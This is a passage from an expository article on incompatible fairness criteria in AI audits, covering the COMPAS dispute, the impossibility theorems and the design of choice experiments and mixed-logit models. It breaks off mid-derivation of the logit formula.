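# Choice experiments and mixed-logit models for choosing between incompatible fairness criteria in AI audits

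## Fairness criteria, audits and why the criteria conflict

Banks, courts, employers and hospitals use AI systems to sort people into categories such as "lend" and "refuse". A fairness audit checks whether such a system treats different groups alike, such as women and men, or Black and white defendants. To do this, the auditor needs a fairness criterion, which is a statistical condition that the system's decisions must meet across groups. Researchers have proposed dozens, and in most real populations a system that meets one exactly must fail another, so somebody has to choose. One proposal is to let the public's preferences guide the choice and to measure them with a discrete choice experiment. This is a survey in which people repeatedly choose between described options, in this case hypothetical AI systems that are unfair in different ways. Researchers then fit a mixed-logit model to the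 answers to estimate how much weight people give to each kind of unfairness and how widely the weights vary from person to person.

The case for such a survey rests on the conflict between the criteria, and that conflict is a matter of arithmetic.

### What an audit does

To audit a deployed system, an auditor collects its decisions about many people, finds out what later happened to them, and compares the records by group. A company may commission an audit of its own system, or a regulator, researcher or journalist may do one from outside with whatever records they can obtain.

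The comparison nearly always shows some difference. To decide whether a difference is a pass or a fail, the auditor needs an audit criterion, which is a fairness criterion plus a tolerance, such as "false positive rates no more than five percentage points apart". According to *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023), designers often centre bias audits on a single metric, and the choice of metric depends on value judgments. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), an evaluation of methods for correcting unfair models, warns that a study reporting only one metric can obscure the trade-off practitioners most need to see.

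### The two-by-two table

Suppose a lender uses a system that flags loan applicants it predicts will default, and refuses everyone flagged. Each applicant then belongs in one of four cells, depending on whether the system flags them and whether they would default if given the loan.

| | Not flagged (lender grants the loan) | Flagged (lender refuses the loan) |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | True negative | False positive |
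| Would default | False negative | True positive |

"Positive" here means only that the system predicted the outcome it was looking for, which for the applicant is bad news.

The base rate of a group is the share of its members who would default. Two error rates come from the rows of the table. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of good payers whom the system flags, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of defaulters whom it fails to flag. Precision, also called positive predictive value (PPV), comes from the right-hand column and is the share of flagged people who would default.

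Three fairness criteria follow directly:

- Statistical parity holds when equal shares of each group receive the favorable decision, here the loan.
- Equalized odds holds when the false positive rate is the same in every group and so is the false negative rate.
- Predictive parity holds when precision is the same in every group.

Different fairness criteria address different people's concerns. A good payer who is turned down wants to know how often that happens to good payers in other groups, which the false positive rate measures. A loan officer wants a flag to mean the same thing whoever the applicant is, which requires equal precision across groups.

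The criteria also need different data. An auditor can check statistical parity from the decisions alone, but equalized odds requires a reliable record of the true outcomes. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) gives this as a reason many legal and professional frameworks have adopted statistical parity. The problem is acute in lending because nobody observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The invented example below assumes that the auditor knows this.

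### The dispute over COMPAS

In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers on educational and employment testing found that their definitions of a fair test could not all be satisfied at once (recounted in Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026, *The Pokémon Theorem*). The present debate dates from 2016 and concerns COMPAS, a score that the company Northpointe developed and that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend.

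The investigative newsroom ProPublica audited the score from outside and described its method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Its reporters used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, had scored in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 scored before trial and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and treated every score above "low" as a flag. Their two-by-two tables covered the 7,214 people with a long enough follow-up.

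COMPAS had flagged as higher risk 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend (45%) and 349 of the 1,488 white defendants who did not reoffend (23%). Among defendants who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants.

Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected that conclusion and argued, from a reanalysis of the same data, that the score met predictive parity. The counts broadly support this, since 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants went on to reoffend. ProPublica did not contest this in its reply. It described precision as about 60% for both groups and returned to the wrong predictions, where the two groups differed.

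Both sides had calculated correctly from the same table, but one had read it along the rows and the other down a column.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had applied its two-year cutoff to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did. This error raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. It hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates, but it affected precision more, because precision depends on the base rate. A more serious concern is that arrest records may reflect bias. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) uses causal methods to argue that the COMPAS dataset contains racial bias and that models such as COMPAS make it worse. Equalized odds and predictive parity both treat the recorded outcome as the truth, so any error or bias in the record also affects an audit that uses either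 criterion.

### Why the criteria cannot all hold

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the pattern in the COMPAS data was not a coincidence. Her argument uses only the table. Suppose a group has n members and a base rate of p.

1. The number of true positives is n × p × (1 − FNR), the defaulters whom the system catches.
2. The number of false positives is n × (1 − p) × FPR.
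3. By the definition of precision, the ratio of false positives to true positives is (1 − PPV) / PPV.
4. Putting the first two quantities into that ratio and solving for the false positive rate gives

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

This identity holds for any yes/no system that flags at least some people correctly, however it works inside. If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate, the second and third factors are equal across the groups. If their base rates differ, the first factor differs, so the false positive rates must differ too, unless precision is perfect (a case taken up below).

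In the data Chouldechova used, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Using ProPublica's counts, the first factor, the odds of reoffending, is 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. Even if COMPAS had had the same precision and false negative rate for both groups, its false positive rate would therefore have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants, compared with the observed ratio of 1.9.

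Many systems produce a probability and leave the decision to someone else. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that such scores can meet three fairness conditions at once only if the two groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. Calibration within groups means that, of the people in a group who receive a score of 0.4, 40% have the outcome, and likewise for every other score. Balance for the negative class means that people without the outcome receive the same average score in both groups. Balance for the positive class means the same for people with the outcome. The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, including human judgment.

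Matsui Smola and Smola give a short proof that can be followed with numbers. Suppose the default rates in two groups are 50% and 30%. Calibration requires the average score in each group to equal that group's default rate. Let x be the average score of good payers and y that of defaulters. The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. Then 0.5y + 0.5x = 0.5 in the first group and 0.3y + 0.7x = 0.3 in the second. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which means that every good payer gets a score of zero and every defaulter a score of one, so prediction is perfect.

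The exceptions are slightly wider for yes/no decisions. Matsui Smola and Smola show that equalized odds and predictive parity can coexist at unequal base rates if the system makes no false positives or has no true positives. A lender would meet both criteria without predicting perfectly if it refused only applicants it was certain would default and caught 40% of defaulters in each group, but few lenders are ever certain. A system with no true positives is useless because it never flags a defaulter.

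When base rates differ, a system with any predictive power cannot satisfy both statistical parity and equalized odds. The system flags a share p × (1 − FNR) + (1 − p) × FPR of a group with base rate p. Under equalized odds, the two groups' shares therefore differ by the gap in base rates multiplied by (1 − FNR − FPR). This difference is zero only if the base rates match or the system flags good payers as often as defaulters, and so predicts nothing. Statistical parity and predictive parity, however, can both hold for a yes/no decision. With base rates of 50% and 30%, a lender could refuse 200 out of 1,000 people in each group, 150 of whom would have defaulted. It would then miss 70% of the defaulters in the first group and 50% in the second, which violates equalized odds.

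### Two lending designs

A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants in group A, of whom 500 would default, and 1,000 in group B, of whom 300 would. It is considering two systems, an equal-precision design that meets predictive parity and an equal-error design that meets equalized odds.

| | Equal-precision, A | Equal-precision, B | Equal-error, A | Equal-error, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged and refused | 550 | 231 | 450 | 350 |
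| of whom would default | 400 | 168 | 350 | 210 |
| of whom would repay | 150 | 63 | 100 | 140 |
| Defaulters who get a loan | 100 | 132 | 150 | 90 |
| Precision | 72.7% | 72.7% | 77.8% | 60.0% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 9% | 20% | 20% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 44% | 30% | 30% |
| Share who get a loan | 45.0% | 76.9% | 55.0% | 65.0% |

Chouldechova's identity reproduces the false positive rates of the equal-precision design, giving 1 × 0.375 × 0.80 = 0.30 in group A and 0.429 × 0.375 × 0.56 = 0.09 in group B. The middle factor is the same because both groups have the same precision, but the other two factors differ.

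Each design gives one group a reason to complain. Under the equal-precision design, a good payer in A is more than three times as likely to be turned away as a good payer in B. The equal-error design removes that gap, but refusals then rest on weaker evidence in B, where 40% of the people refused would have repaid, against 22% in A. Neither design meets statistical parity, though the equal-error design comes closer. Its ten-point gap in approvals is the 20-point gap in base rates times 0.5, as the formula above requires.

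If the lender switches from the equal-precision design to the equal-error design, 50 more good payers in group A get a loan, while 77 good payers in group B lose theirs. The lender makes 50 more bad loans in A and 42 fewer in B, a net increase of eight. Across both groups, the number of good payers turned away rises from 213 to 240. The total number of wrong decisions rises from 445 to 480 among 2,000 people, and most of the harm falls on the good payers in group B.

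A lender would make such a switch by setting a separate cutoff on the risk score for each group. *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States* (Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues, 2025) gives a small lending example. A single cutoff for both groups classifies 70% of applicants correctly but approves 83% of good payers in one group and only 60% in the other. Lowering the cutoff for the second group raises its approval rate among good payers to 80% but reduces accuracy to 65%. Using different cutoffs may also invite a legal challenge.

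*Algorithm Design* (Liang, Lu and Mu, 2023) counts one system as better than another, whatever weight a designer puts on accuracy or fairness, only if it has lower error in both groups and a smaller difference between them. The systems that no other system beats in this sense form a frontier, and the best point on it depends on the designer's preferences. Neither of the lender's two designs beats the other by this test. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the error rate in A is 25% under either design, while in B it is 19.5% under the equal-precision design and 23% under the equal-error design. A designer who wants the fewest mistakes overall would pick the equal-precision design, and one who wants the groups' error rates as close as possible would pick the equal-error design. A designer who looks only at the group with the higher error rate has no reason to prefer either.

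How a system is used narrows the choice of criterion somewhat. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, and equal false positive rates for a decision to detain someone. For a clinical score that a physician reads, it favors calibration. These are sensible starting points, though detention is the use over which ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed. Lending is no clearer, since a wrong refusal harms the applicant, while a bad loan harms the lender and often the borrower.

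### When near enough is good enough

Both impossibility results, as stated so far, concern exact equality, which no auditor demands. Bell and colleagues raised this objection and asked how many ways a system could keep false positive rates, false negative rates and precision each within a small margin across groups. They searched a grid of possible values by computer and found 3,640 feasible combinations when they allowed no difference, all with equal base rates. With a ten-point margin, the count rose to 199,314. With a five-point margin, they still found many feasible combinations as long as base rates differed by less than 20 points, and they note that differences of 10 to 15 points are common.

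They then tested five real datasets, including Taiwanese loan records and Ukrainian school examinations, which gave 32 combinations of an outcome and a sensitive attribute. For each combination, an optimization program searched for a set of people whose selection would satisfy all three constraints, with precision capped at 70%. It found such a set for at least one size in all but 3 of the 32 cases. In the loan data, where 20.9% of women and 24.2% of men defaulted, it found a suitable selection at every size tested. One of the 3 failures was a German-language examination, where the base rates were 27.0% for rural pupils and 8.6% for urban pupils.

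This corrects the way people often cite the theorems, but it is limited because the optimization program selected people using their true outcomes. A working system has to find such people from their application forms, and Bell and colleagues leave open how to build one that does.

The second limit is cost, as the invented lender illustrates. Bell and colleagues also use its base rates of 50% and 30%. Suppose the lender keeps the equal-precision design but refuses only some of the people it flags, chosen at random: 165 of the 550 in A and 110 of the 231 in B. On average, it will be right about 120 of them in A and 80 in B. Precision stays at 72.7% in both groups. The false positive rates are 9.0% and 4.3%, and the false negative rates are 76.0% and 73.3%, so every gap is under five points and the lender passes on both criteria. But it now lends to 600 people who will default, up from 232.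 A real lender would do better by refusing the riskiest applicants first. Still, the example shows why near-satisfaction is easier when a system selects few people, as Bell and colleagues found. A system that flags hardly anyone has low false positive rates in every group, so those rates cannot differ much.

Kleinberg and colleagues had anticipated the approximate case. They proved that a score can nearly meet their three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. A bound by Matsui Smola and Smola shows how accurate the score must be, given the size of the tolerance relative to the gap in base rates. For example, if a calibrated score is used on two groups with base rates 20 points apart, and the average scores of good payers, and those of defaulters, may differ by five points between the groups, the score must be within 0.25 of the truth on average. A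 decent predictor might manage that. With a one-point tolerance, the score must be within 0.05, which hardly any predictor of human behavior could achieve. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, because the conditions can nearly hold together when the tolerance is large enough relative to the gap in base rates.

Other ways around the theorems change the problem. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes earlier work that requires calibration only of the scores and equal error rates only of the decisions made from them, so neither has to meet both criteria. The paper also allows people to change their behavior in response to the decision rule, and shows that equal error rates and predictive parity can then both hold. An auditor of a system already in use has less freedom because the scores, cutoffs and population are fixed.

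Where base rates are close, as in the Taiwanese loan data, an auditor can reasonably require several criteria at once with a five-point tolerance, and there is little point in arguing over which one is right. Elsewhere, someone still has to set the tolerance for each criterion, and a looser tolerance on one is a judgment that it matters less. Someone also has to decide how many extra bad loans, or extra refusals of good payers, to accept in exchange for near-equality. The auditor must also judge the system actually under review. If that system is the equal-precision design, the auditor cannot decide whether it passes from the finding that a different system could have come close on every criterion.

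A longer checklist doesn't solve the problem either. *The Pokémon Theorem* proves that a system can satisfy any finite list of criteria while the groups still differ in a way that another criterion would detect. The paper concludes that people should deliberately choose criteria to suit the setting. It suggests that a court might care most about equal error rates, and an employer about selecting equal shares of each group.

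### Putting the choice to the public

Kleinberg and colleagues expressly decline to recommend how to resolve the conflict, and Chouldechova writes that fairness "is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". This leaves open who should decide, but at present developers and auditors do, mostly by default. Mourali and colleagues point out that philosophers and legal scholars have argued over these trade-offs at length while the general public's views have been missing, and they hold that democratic policy needs those views. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) had already reviewed 39 empirical studies of what people consider fair in algorithms, almost all from Western democracies. An auditor, however, needs more specific information. For the invented lender, the auditor would have to know whether people accept 77 more wrongly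 refused applicants in group B in return for 50 fewer in group A and equal error rates, and at what numbers they would change their minds. A choice experiment aims to measure how much of one criterion people would give up for another, by turning the criteria into features of hypothetical systems and asking people to choose between those systems.

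## Turning fairness criteria into choice tasks

In a choice experiment, the researcher describes each option by a list of attributes, such as "good payers refused a loan", and gives each attribute a level, such as 20 in every 100. The researcher then pairs the options and asks each respondent to choose one option from each of several pairs. The answers show how people trade one attribute against another only if the attributes vary separately, which is hard to do with fairness measures because they are mathematically linked.

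*Determinants of Citizen Acceptability of Predictive Tools in Children's Social Care* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2025) illustrates most of the decisions involved. It describes a plan to ask about 2,200 UK adults to choose between programs that help social workers screen reports of children at risk. The protocol fixed in advance both the questions and the mixed-logit models for analyzing the answers.

### Attributes and levels

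The options in each choice task have to be systems, whereas many studies of fairness ask people to choose between individuals. Hannan, Chen and Joseph (2021), in *Who Gets What, According to Whom*, showed 747 crowdworkers ten pairs of people described by age, race, occupation, criminal history and other traits. Respondents decided who should get a benefit, such as a tuition stipend, or who should lose one. An auditor can learn from their answers which personal traits people think should count, but not how people would trade errors in one group against errors in another.

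Bogiatzis-Gibbons described each program by five attributes. Three concern procedure: whether the program makes a recommendation or a preliminary decision that stands unless the social worker overrides it, how open and understandable the information about the program is, and who can see how it reached its prediction about a specific child. The other two concern mistakes. Respondents read that, of every 100 children referred, social workers on their own miss 10 who are at risk and wrongly investigate 10 who are safe. Each program reduces each of these numbers by 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. In the questionnaire's sample task, one program spares all 10 safe children an investigation but finds 2 of the 10 at-risk children whom social workers miss. The other spares 6 and finds all 10.

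At these levels, no program makes either mistake more often than the social workers already do. A lender that moves its cutoff usually makes one mistake less often and the other more often, so a lending survey would need levels above and below the current figure. None of the five attributes compares groups. A survey about fairness criteria needs separate error figures for each group, which doubles the number of error attributes.

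A choice task has room for only a few fairness measures. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, reviewed 28 choice experiments, which used three to eight attributes each, most often six. Six attributes are just enough to show the false positive rate, false negative rate and precision for each of two groups.

### A sample lending task

The invented lender's two designs make a complete task. The respondent first reads some background:

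> A bank receives loan applications from two groups. Of every 100 applicants in group A, 50 would fail to repay, compared with 30 of every 100 in group B. The bank cannot know in advance who will fail to repay, so it wants a computer program to decide whom to refuse. Both programs below make mistakes. Which one should the bank use?

| | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Of every 100 people in group A who would repay, number refused a loan | 30 | 20 |
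| Of every 100 people in group B who would repay, number refused a loan | 9 | 20 |
| Of every 100 people in group A who would not repay, number given a loan | 20 | 30 |
| Of every 100 people in group B who would not repay, number given a loan | 44 | 30 |
| Of every 100 people refused in group A, number who would have repaid | 27 | 22 |
| Of every 100 people refused in group B, number who would have repaid | 27 | 40 |
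| Your choice | ☐ | ☐ |

Program 1 is the equal-precision design and Program 2 is the equal-error design. The last two rows give 100 minus precision, and the rows above them give the false positive and false negative rates.

The table is hard to read because each pair of rows counts out of a different 100 people. Counting everything per 100 applicants, much as Bogiatzis-Gibbons counts per 100 referred children, would be simpler but misleading with two groups. Program 2 meets equalized odds, yet per 100 applicants it wrongly refuses 10 people in group A and 14 in group B. These numbers differ only because group B contains more good payers. A respondent who wants good payers to face the same risk of refusal in both groups might therefore reject the program that achieves this. The children's survey avoids this problem because it doesn't compare groups. However, its respondents cannot work out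 a false positive rate because they are never told how many of the 100 children are at risk, and any number from 10 to 90 would fit the figures.

Percentages make it even easier to lose track of the denominator. In a sample task from Mourali and colleagues, an algorithm is 90% accurate overall and women are "20% more likely to be misclassified than men". Respondents who interpret the 20% differently are judging different systems. With equal numbers of women and men, a relative difference of 20% means the algorithm misclassifies about 11% of women and 9% of men. A difference of 20 percentage points means it misclassifies 20% of women and no men.

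### Systems that cannot exist

If a researcher treats the six rows as six attributes and draws each level independently, one draw might give both groups a false positive rate of 20%, a false negative rate of 30% and precision of 75%. No such system can exist for this lender, because at those error rates Chouldechova's identity fixes precision at 78% in group A and 60% in group B.

Most draws would fail in the same way. Suppose each error rate can be 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, and precision can be 60%, 70%, 80% or 90%, giving 64 combinations for each group. Each of the 16 pairs of error rates implies a single value of precision, so even with generous rounding only about a quarter of the combinations are possible. For two groups, the share falls to about one in sixteen. Using gaps between groups as attributes does not help, because the impossibility theorem rules out an option that many respondents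 would choose. That option has no gap in false positive rates, false negative rates or precision, which is impossible when base rates differ, apart from a few exceptional cases.

Whether impossible options do harm depends on how people form their preferences. If someone dislikes a ten-point gap in precision equally whatever the error rates are, impossible options are useful because they let the researcher change precision alone, and the resulting weights still apply to real systems. But if someone cares about precision only when a system refuses many people, an average taken mostly over impossible systems may be a poor guide to choices between possible ones. Options that are better on every attribute cause a further problem, since choosing one involves no trade-off.

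If respondents see only possible systems, however, several gaps change at once. Between Program 1 and Program 2, the gap in false positive rates falls from 21 points to zero and the gap in false negative rates from 24 points to zero, while the gap in precision rises from zero to 18 points. A respondent who picks Program 2 may care about either error rate or both, and the choice does not show which.

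Adding more pairs solves only part of this. Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, note that a two-by-two table has only two free quantities once the base rate is fixed. Two groups therefore have four, such as the two error rates in each group. Precision follows from them through a curved formula, so a statistical model can in principle separate its effect, although with difficulty. Overall accuracy is worse, because it is a plain weighted sum of the same four rates. For the invented lender, the share of wrong decisions is

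0.25 × FPR(A) + 0.25 × FNR(A) + 0.35 × FPR(B) + 0.15 × FNR(B).

If a model already has a separate weight for each of these rates, researchers cannot also estimate a weight for overall accuracy, however large the sample. Nor can they estimate one for the difference in approval rates, which is the concern of statistical parity.

Some systems are arithmetically possible, but no one could build them. A lender that refused no good payers and caught every defaulter would not violate any arithmetic identity, but no lender has data that good. The children's survey includes such systems. Its two error attributes can take any pair of levels without contradiction, but one program in 36 eliminates every mistake. More than a quarter of respondents would see at least one perfect program in their six tasks.

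Bogiatzis-Gibbons considered linking the two error attributes but kept them independent, with every level equally likely. In the protocol, Bogiatzis-Gibbons acknowledges advice that options should be realistic, but gives two reasons for not following it. Nobody knew how strongly the two errors are correlated in practice, so any link would have been a guess. Respondents were also less likely to find a combination odd than they would be with, say, hypothetical politicians. This is reasonable for a survey with two error attributes and no groups, and it makes the two effects as easy to separate as possible. It would be harder to defend in a survey of fairness criteria, where the researcher knows exactly how the measures depend on one another.

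### Keeping the options possible

One remedy is to derive every displayed number from a few underlying quantities. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* identifies two ways in which the groups an algorithm evaluates can differ: their base rates and the accuracy of the data about their members. Given these two quantities, a cutoff for each group, and an assumption about how risk scores are distributed, the researcher can calculate the whole table.

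In group A, for example, suppose the risk scores of good payers and of defaulters each follow a bell curve with the same spread, and the average defaulter scores 1.37 standard deviations higher than the average good payer. A cutoff that flags 30% of good payers then catches 80% of defaulters, and one that flags 20% catches 70%, which are group A's figures under the lender's two designs. A cutoff that flags 10% of good payers would catch only 53% of defaulters. The researcher varies the cutoffs and the quality of the data, calculates the rates and shows respondents the ones they need. A system with both error rates at 10% would appear only if the researcher assumed much better data, with the two averages nearly twice as far apart.

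Computer scientists have also used paired comparisons to find out what one expert wants from a classifier. Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues plot true positives against true negatives and show that the possible systems fill a rounded region with two corners, "flag everyone" and "flag no one". Systems that flag everybody above a cutoff lie along the region's upper edge. The researchers can recover the expert's weights with few questions by asking the expert to compare pairs of systems on that edge and narrowing the range after each answer.

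*Fair Performance Metric Elicitation* (Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo, 2020) points out that overall performance and unfairness tend to move together when there are several groups. It therefore takes every group's error rates from a region that is possible for all groups, so that any combination across groups is possible too. When all groups have the same rates, there is no unfairness, and the answers depend only on how the person weighs the mistakes themselves. One weakness of the method here is that the region is centered on a system that decides at random, so for yes/no decisions half of it consists of systems that do worse than guessing. Another is that the method measures unfairness only by gaps in error rates, so it cannot compare equalized odds with predictive parity.

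Mourali and colleagues derived only one level, the accuracy of the "equal impact" algorithm, from another. They set it 5, 10 or 20 points below the accuracy of the "equal treatment" algorithm, which was 90%, 80% or 70%. Choosing equal impact over equal treatment therefore always meant accepting more mistakes, but respondents could not see who would bear them.

A second remedy, routine in health research, is to block impossible combinations. *Chronically ill patients' preferences for a financial incentive in a lifestyle intervention* allowed a reward at the start of a program only for registering, because participants could not yet have met any other requirement. *Patient preferences regarding treatment options for Waldenström's macroglobulinemia*, a study of patients with a rare blood cancer, merged how, how often and where a drug is given into one attribute, so that no option offered an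 intravenous drug at home.

Blocking works when few combinations are impossible. Jonker, Donkers and colleagues (2018), in *Attribute level overlap (and color coding) can reduce task complexity*, warn that excluding many combinations makes estimates much less precise and can make some effects impossible to estimate at any sample size. A researcher who starts with the six lending attributes would have to exclude about fifteen of every sixteen combinations. It is better to generate a long list of possible systems first, then choose the pairs in which the attributes are least correlated.

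Varying the base rates from one task to the next also helps. Within a task, both programs must have the same base rates because they would serve the same applicants. Suppose 30% of applicants in both groups would default, and the two programs keep the error rates shown in the sample task. Program 1 now has precision of 53% in group A and 73% in group B, while Program 2 has 60% in both. Program 2 therefore has the smaller gap on every measure, although none of the error rates has changed. If Program 1 loses support in this version, precision is a likely reason. Another possible reason is that group A now contains more good payers, so each percentage point of false positives affects more people. Varying the base rates also gives respondents two more numbers to keep track of.

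### What respondents see

A researcher can show respondents either the gap between groups or the two rates behind it. Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, showed the rates. They surveyed about 9,000 US adults, some about bail and some about bank loans. In the loan version, each decision-maker had a default rate, a false positive rate for white applicants and another for minority applicants, all drawn independently from the whole numbers 0 to 10. The range for bail was 10 to 50. The introduction explained why unequal false positive rates raise concerns about discrimination, but the table did not show the difference because Bansak and Paulson wanted to see whether people would take it into account without a visual prompt.

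In this design, unfairness (the size of the difference) is uncorrelated with either group's rate across the whole range, because very high and very low rates both tend to produce large differences. Bansak and Paulson acknowledge that some respondents may not bother to subtract one rate from the other. The default rate covers both groups together, so respondents also could not compare the groups' false negative rates or precision. The narrow range implies very accurate decisions if many applicants are risky. For the invented lender, even a system with the worst value on all three attributes would have to catch 85% of defaulters while refusing only 10% of good payers.

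Showing respondents only the gap between two groups' rates saves them the subtraction, but a ten-point gap could mean 30% against 20% or 11% against 1%. Someone who rejects the system may object to the inequality or to a high rate they assume it reflects. Researchers could measure how much displaying the gap affects choices by showing both rates to every respondent and adding the gap for a random half.

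Researchers also have to decide whether to name the groups. Bansak and Paulson named white and minority applicants, and Mourali and colleagues named women, people of color or people with disabilities. Naming the groups makes the task more like a real audit and lets researchers test whether people consider a mistake worse when it falls on a particular group. But the answers then also reflect attitudes toward those groups, and telling respondents that half of a named group would default may itself influence them. Masked groups, such as A and B, are better suited to a criterion meant to apply whichever group is worse off, but they leave out any history of discrimination that might justify treating errors affecting one group as more serious.

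With either choice, respondents do not learn what a mistake does to the person affected. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* observes that statistical criteria do not specify whose errors matter or how harm grows with mistakes. Mourali and colleagues partly addressed this by making the severity of the consequences an attribute. In the severe version of the loan task, people refused a loan usually faced difficulties such as foreclosure, eviction or poverty.

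Bogiatzis-Gibbons requires respondents to pick one of the two programs. *Social Preferences for Orphan Drugs* asked the French public which of two treatments the state should pay for, but also let people approve neither. That option matters for audits because an auditor has to pass or fail a system, and a person may prefer one of two systems while finding both unacceptable. However, every "neither" leaves the researcher with less information about the trade-off between the two. The survey must also explain what would happen if neither were chosen, for example that loan officers would decide. A compromise is to add a separate rating. After each choice, Bansak and Paulson asked people to rate both decision-makers from 1 to 7, and Mourali and colleagues asked how acceptable each algorithm was.

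### Choosing the tasks and the sample

No respondent can see every pair of options, because even four attributes with three levels each give 81 options and 3,240 pairs, as *Preferences for Mobile App Features* calculates. Bogiatzis-Gibbons has a computer draw the levels at random for each respondent. The main alternative is a statistically efficient design, in which software searches for the set of tasks that should give the most precise estimates. The usual measure of precision is the D-error, which combines the expected uncertainty in all the coefficients, including how well the researcher can tell them apart. Of the 25 experiments in Zhang and colleagues' review that reported their method, 13 used D-efficient or D-optimal designs.

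An efficient design requires a guess at the answers, because the most informative pairs are those that people find hard to decide between. Researchers usually get this guess from a pilot. *Social Preferences for Orphan Drugs* designed its pilot as if no attribute mattered, used the results to design 36 tasks for the main survey and gave each person 12 of them. According to *The Dimensionality of a Choice Experiment*, a textbook chapter on survey design, random designs are more robust if the researcher later fits a different model, but they yield less information per answer. The chapter also describes C-efficient designs, which minimize the uncertainty in ratios of coefficients. Trade-off rates are such ratios, so a C-efficient selection from a list of possible systems would suit a fairness survey well.

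Bogiatzis-Gibbons planned six choice tasks, plus a repeat of the first with the two programs swapped to check consistency. Bansak and Paulson used 10, and Mourali and colleagues used 12. *The Dimensionality of a Choice Experiment* considers worries about fatigue exaggerated and cites a study in which people completed 26 tasks without clear signs of fatigue. But much of this evidence comes from transport and environmental surveys, and reading a table of error rates for two groups may be more tiring.

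Tasks become easier when some attributes have the same level in both options. Jonker and colleagues tested this with 3,320 Dutch adults, who each received 21 tasks about health states with five attributes. When three of the five attributes were the same in both options, dropout fell from 13.7% to 9.6% and choices became 30% more consistent. Adding shades of purple to mark better and worse levels reduced dropout to 7.3%. In a lending survey, a researcher could keep all of group A's figures the same in both programs and vary only group B's. This creates no impossible programs, because the arithmetic linking the measures applies within each group.

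A common rule of thumb for the sample size N is N > 500c / (a × t), where c is the largest number of levels of any attribute, a is the number of options per task and t is the number of tasks per person. The rule gave 107 people in *Differentiated Care Preferences of Stable Patients on Antiretroviral Therapy in Zambia*, but the researchers aimed for at least 300. It would give 250 for the children's survey. *Methodology to derive preference for health screening programmes using discrete choice experiments*, a review of such studies, cautions that rules of thumb are not meant to be accurate.

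Bogiatzis-Gibbons set the sample size at 2,211 people by dividing a £6,000 budget by the cost of ten minutes at the UK minimum wage plus the survey platform's fee. That sample can detect an average marginal component effect (AMCE) of three percentage points, where the AMCE is the average change in the probability that people choose an option when one attribute changes level. Correcting for inconsistent answers raises the smallest detectable effect to 3.9 points, and detecting two points would take 4,904 people. Mourali and colleagues, with 1,975 people and twice as many tasks each, calculated an 88% chance of detecting an effect of 2.5 points. The children's social care survey was planned for July and August 2025, and its AEA RCT Registry entry, *Public Attitudes Towards AI in Children's Social Care* (2025), contained no results when last updated that July.

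These calculations cover the average effect of one attribute at a time. To test whether people care more about a gap in precision when a system refuses many applicants, researchers must estimate an interaction between attributes. *The Dimensionality of a Choice Experiment* notes that this typically takes a much larger sample.

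## How the mixed-logit model represents disagreement about fairness

To turn respondents' choices into weights on different kinds of unfairness, the researcher needs a model of how people choose. Researchers usually use a random utility model, in which each option has some utility for a person and the person picks the option with the most. The mixed logit is a random utility model in which the weights differ from person to person. It developed from a simpler model, the plain logit, and most of its features address the plain logit's weaknesses.

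### Random utility and the logit formula

A person's utility from an option is U = V + ε. The researcher can calculate V from the attributes. The error ε covers everything else that affected the choice, such as a misread row or a consideration that the survey left out. For the lending programs, suppose that only two gaps between the groups matter, both in percentage points:

V = −b_F × (gap in false positive rates) − b_P × (gap in precision)

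To keep the arithmetic short, this example ignores the gap in false negative rates. That leaves the equal-precision design with a false positive gap of 21 points and the equal-error design with a precision gap of 17.8 points. Someone with b_F = 0.04 and b_P = 0.05 values the two designs almost equally, with V at −0.84 for the equal-precision design and −0.89 for the equal-error design.

Because the researcher never observes ε, the model can only give the probability of each choice. The logit formula follows if the errors are independent and have a type I extreme-value (Gumbel) distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the probability of an error below x is exp(−exp(−x)). For two options with d = V₁ − V₂, the derivation takes three steps.

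1. If option 1's error is x, the person chooses option 1 whenever option 2's error is below x + d. The probability of this is exp(−exp(−(x + d))).
2. Since x could take any value, the researcher averages this probability over x by multiplying it by the density of x, exp(−x) × exp(−exp(−x)), and integrating.
3. Substituting t = exp(−x) turns the integral into that of exp(−t(1 + exp(−d))) from zero to infinity, which is 1 / (1 + exp(−d)).

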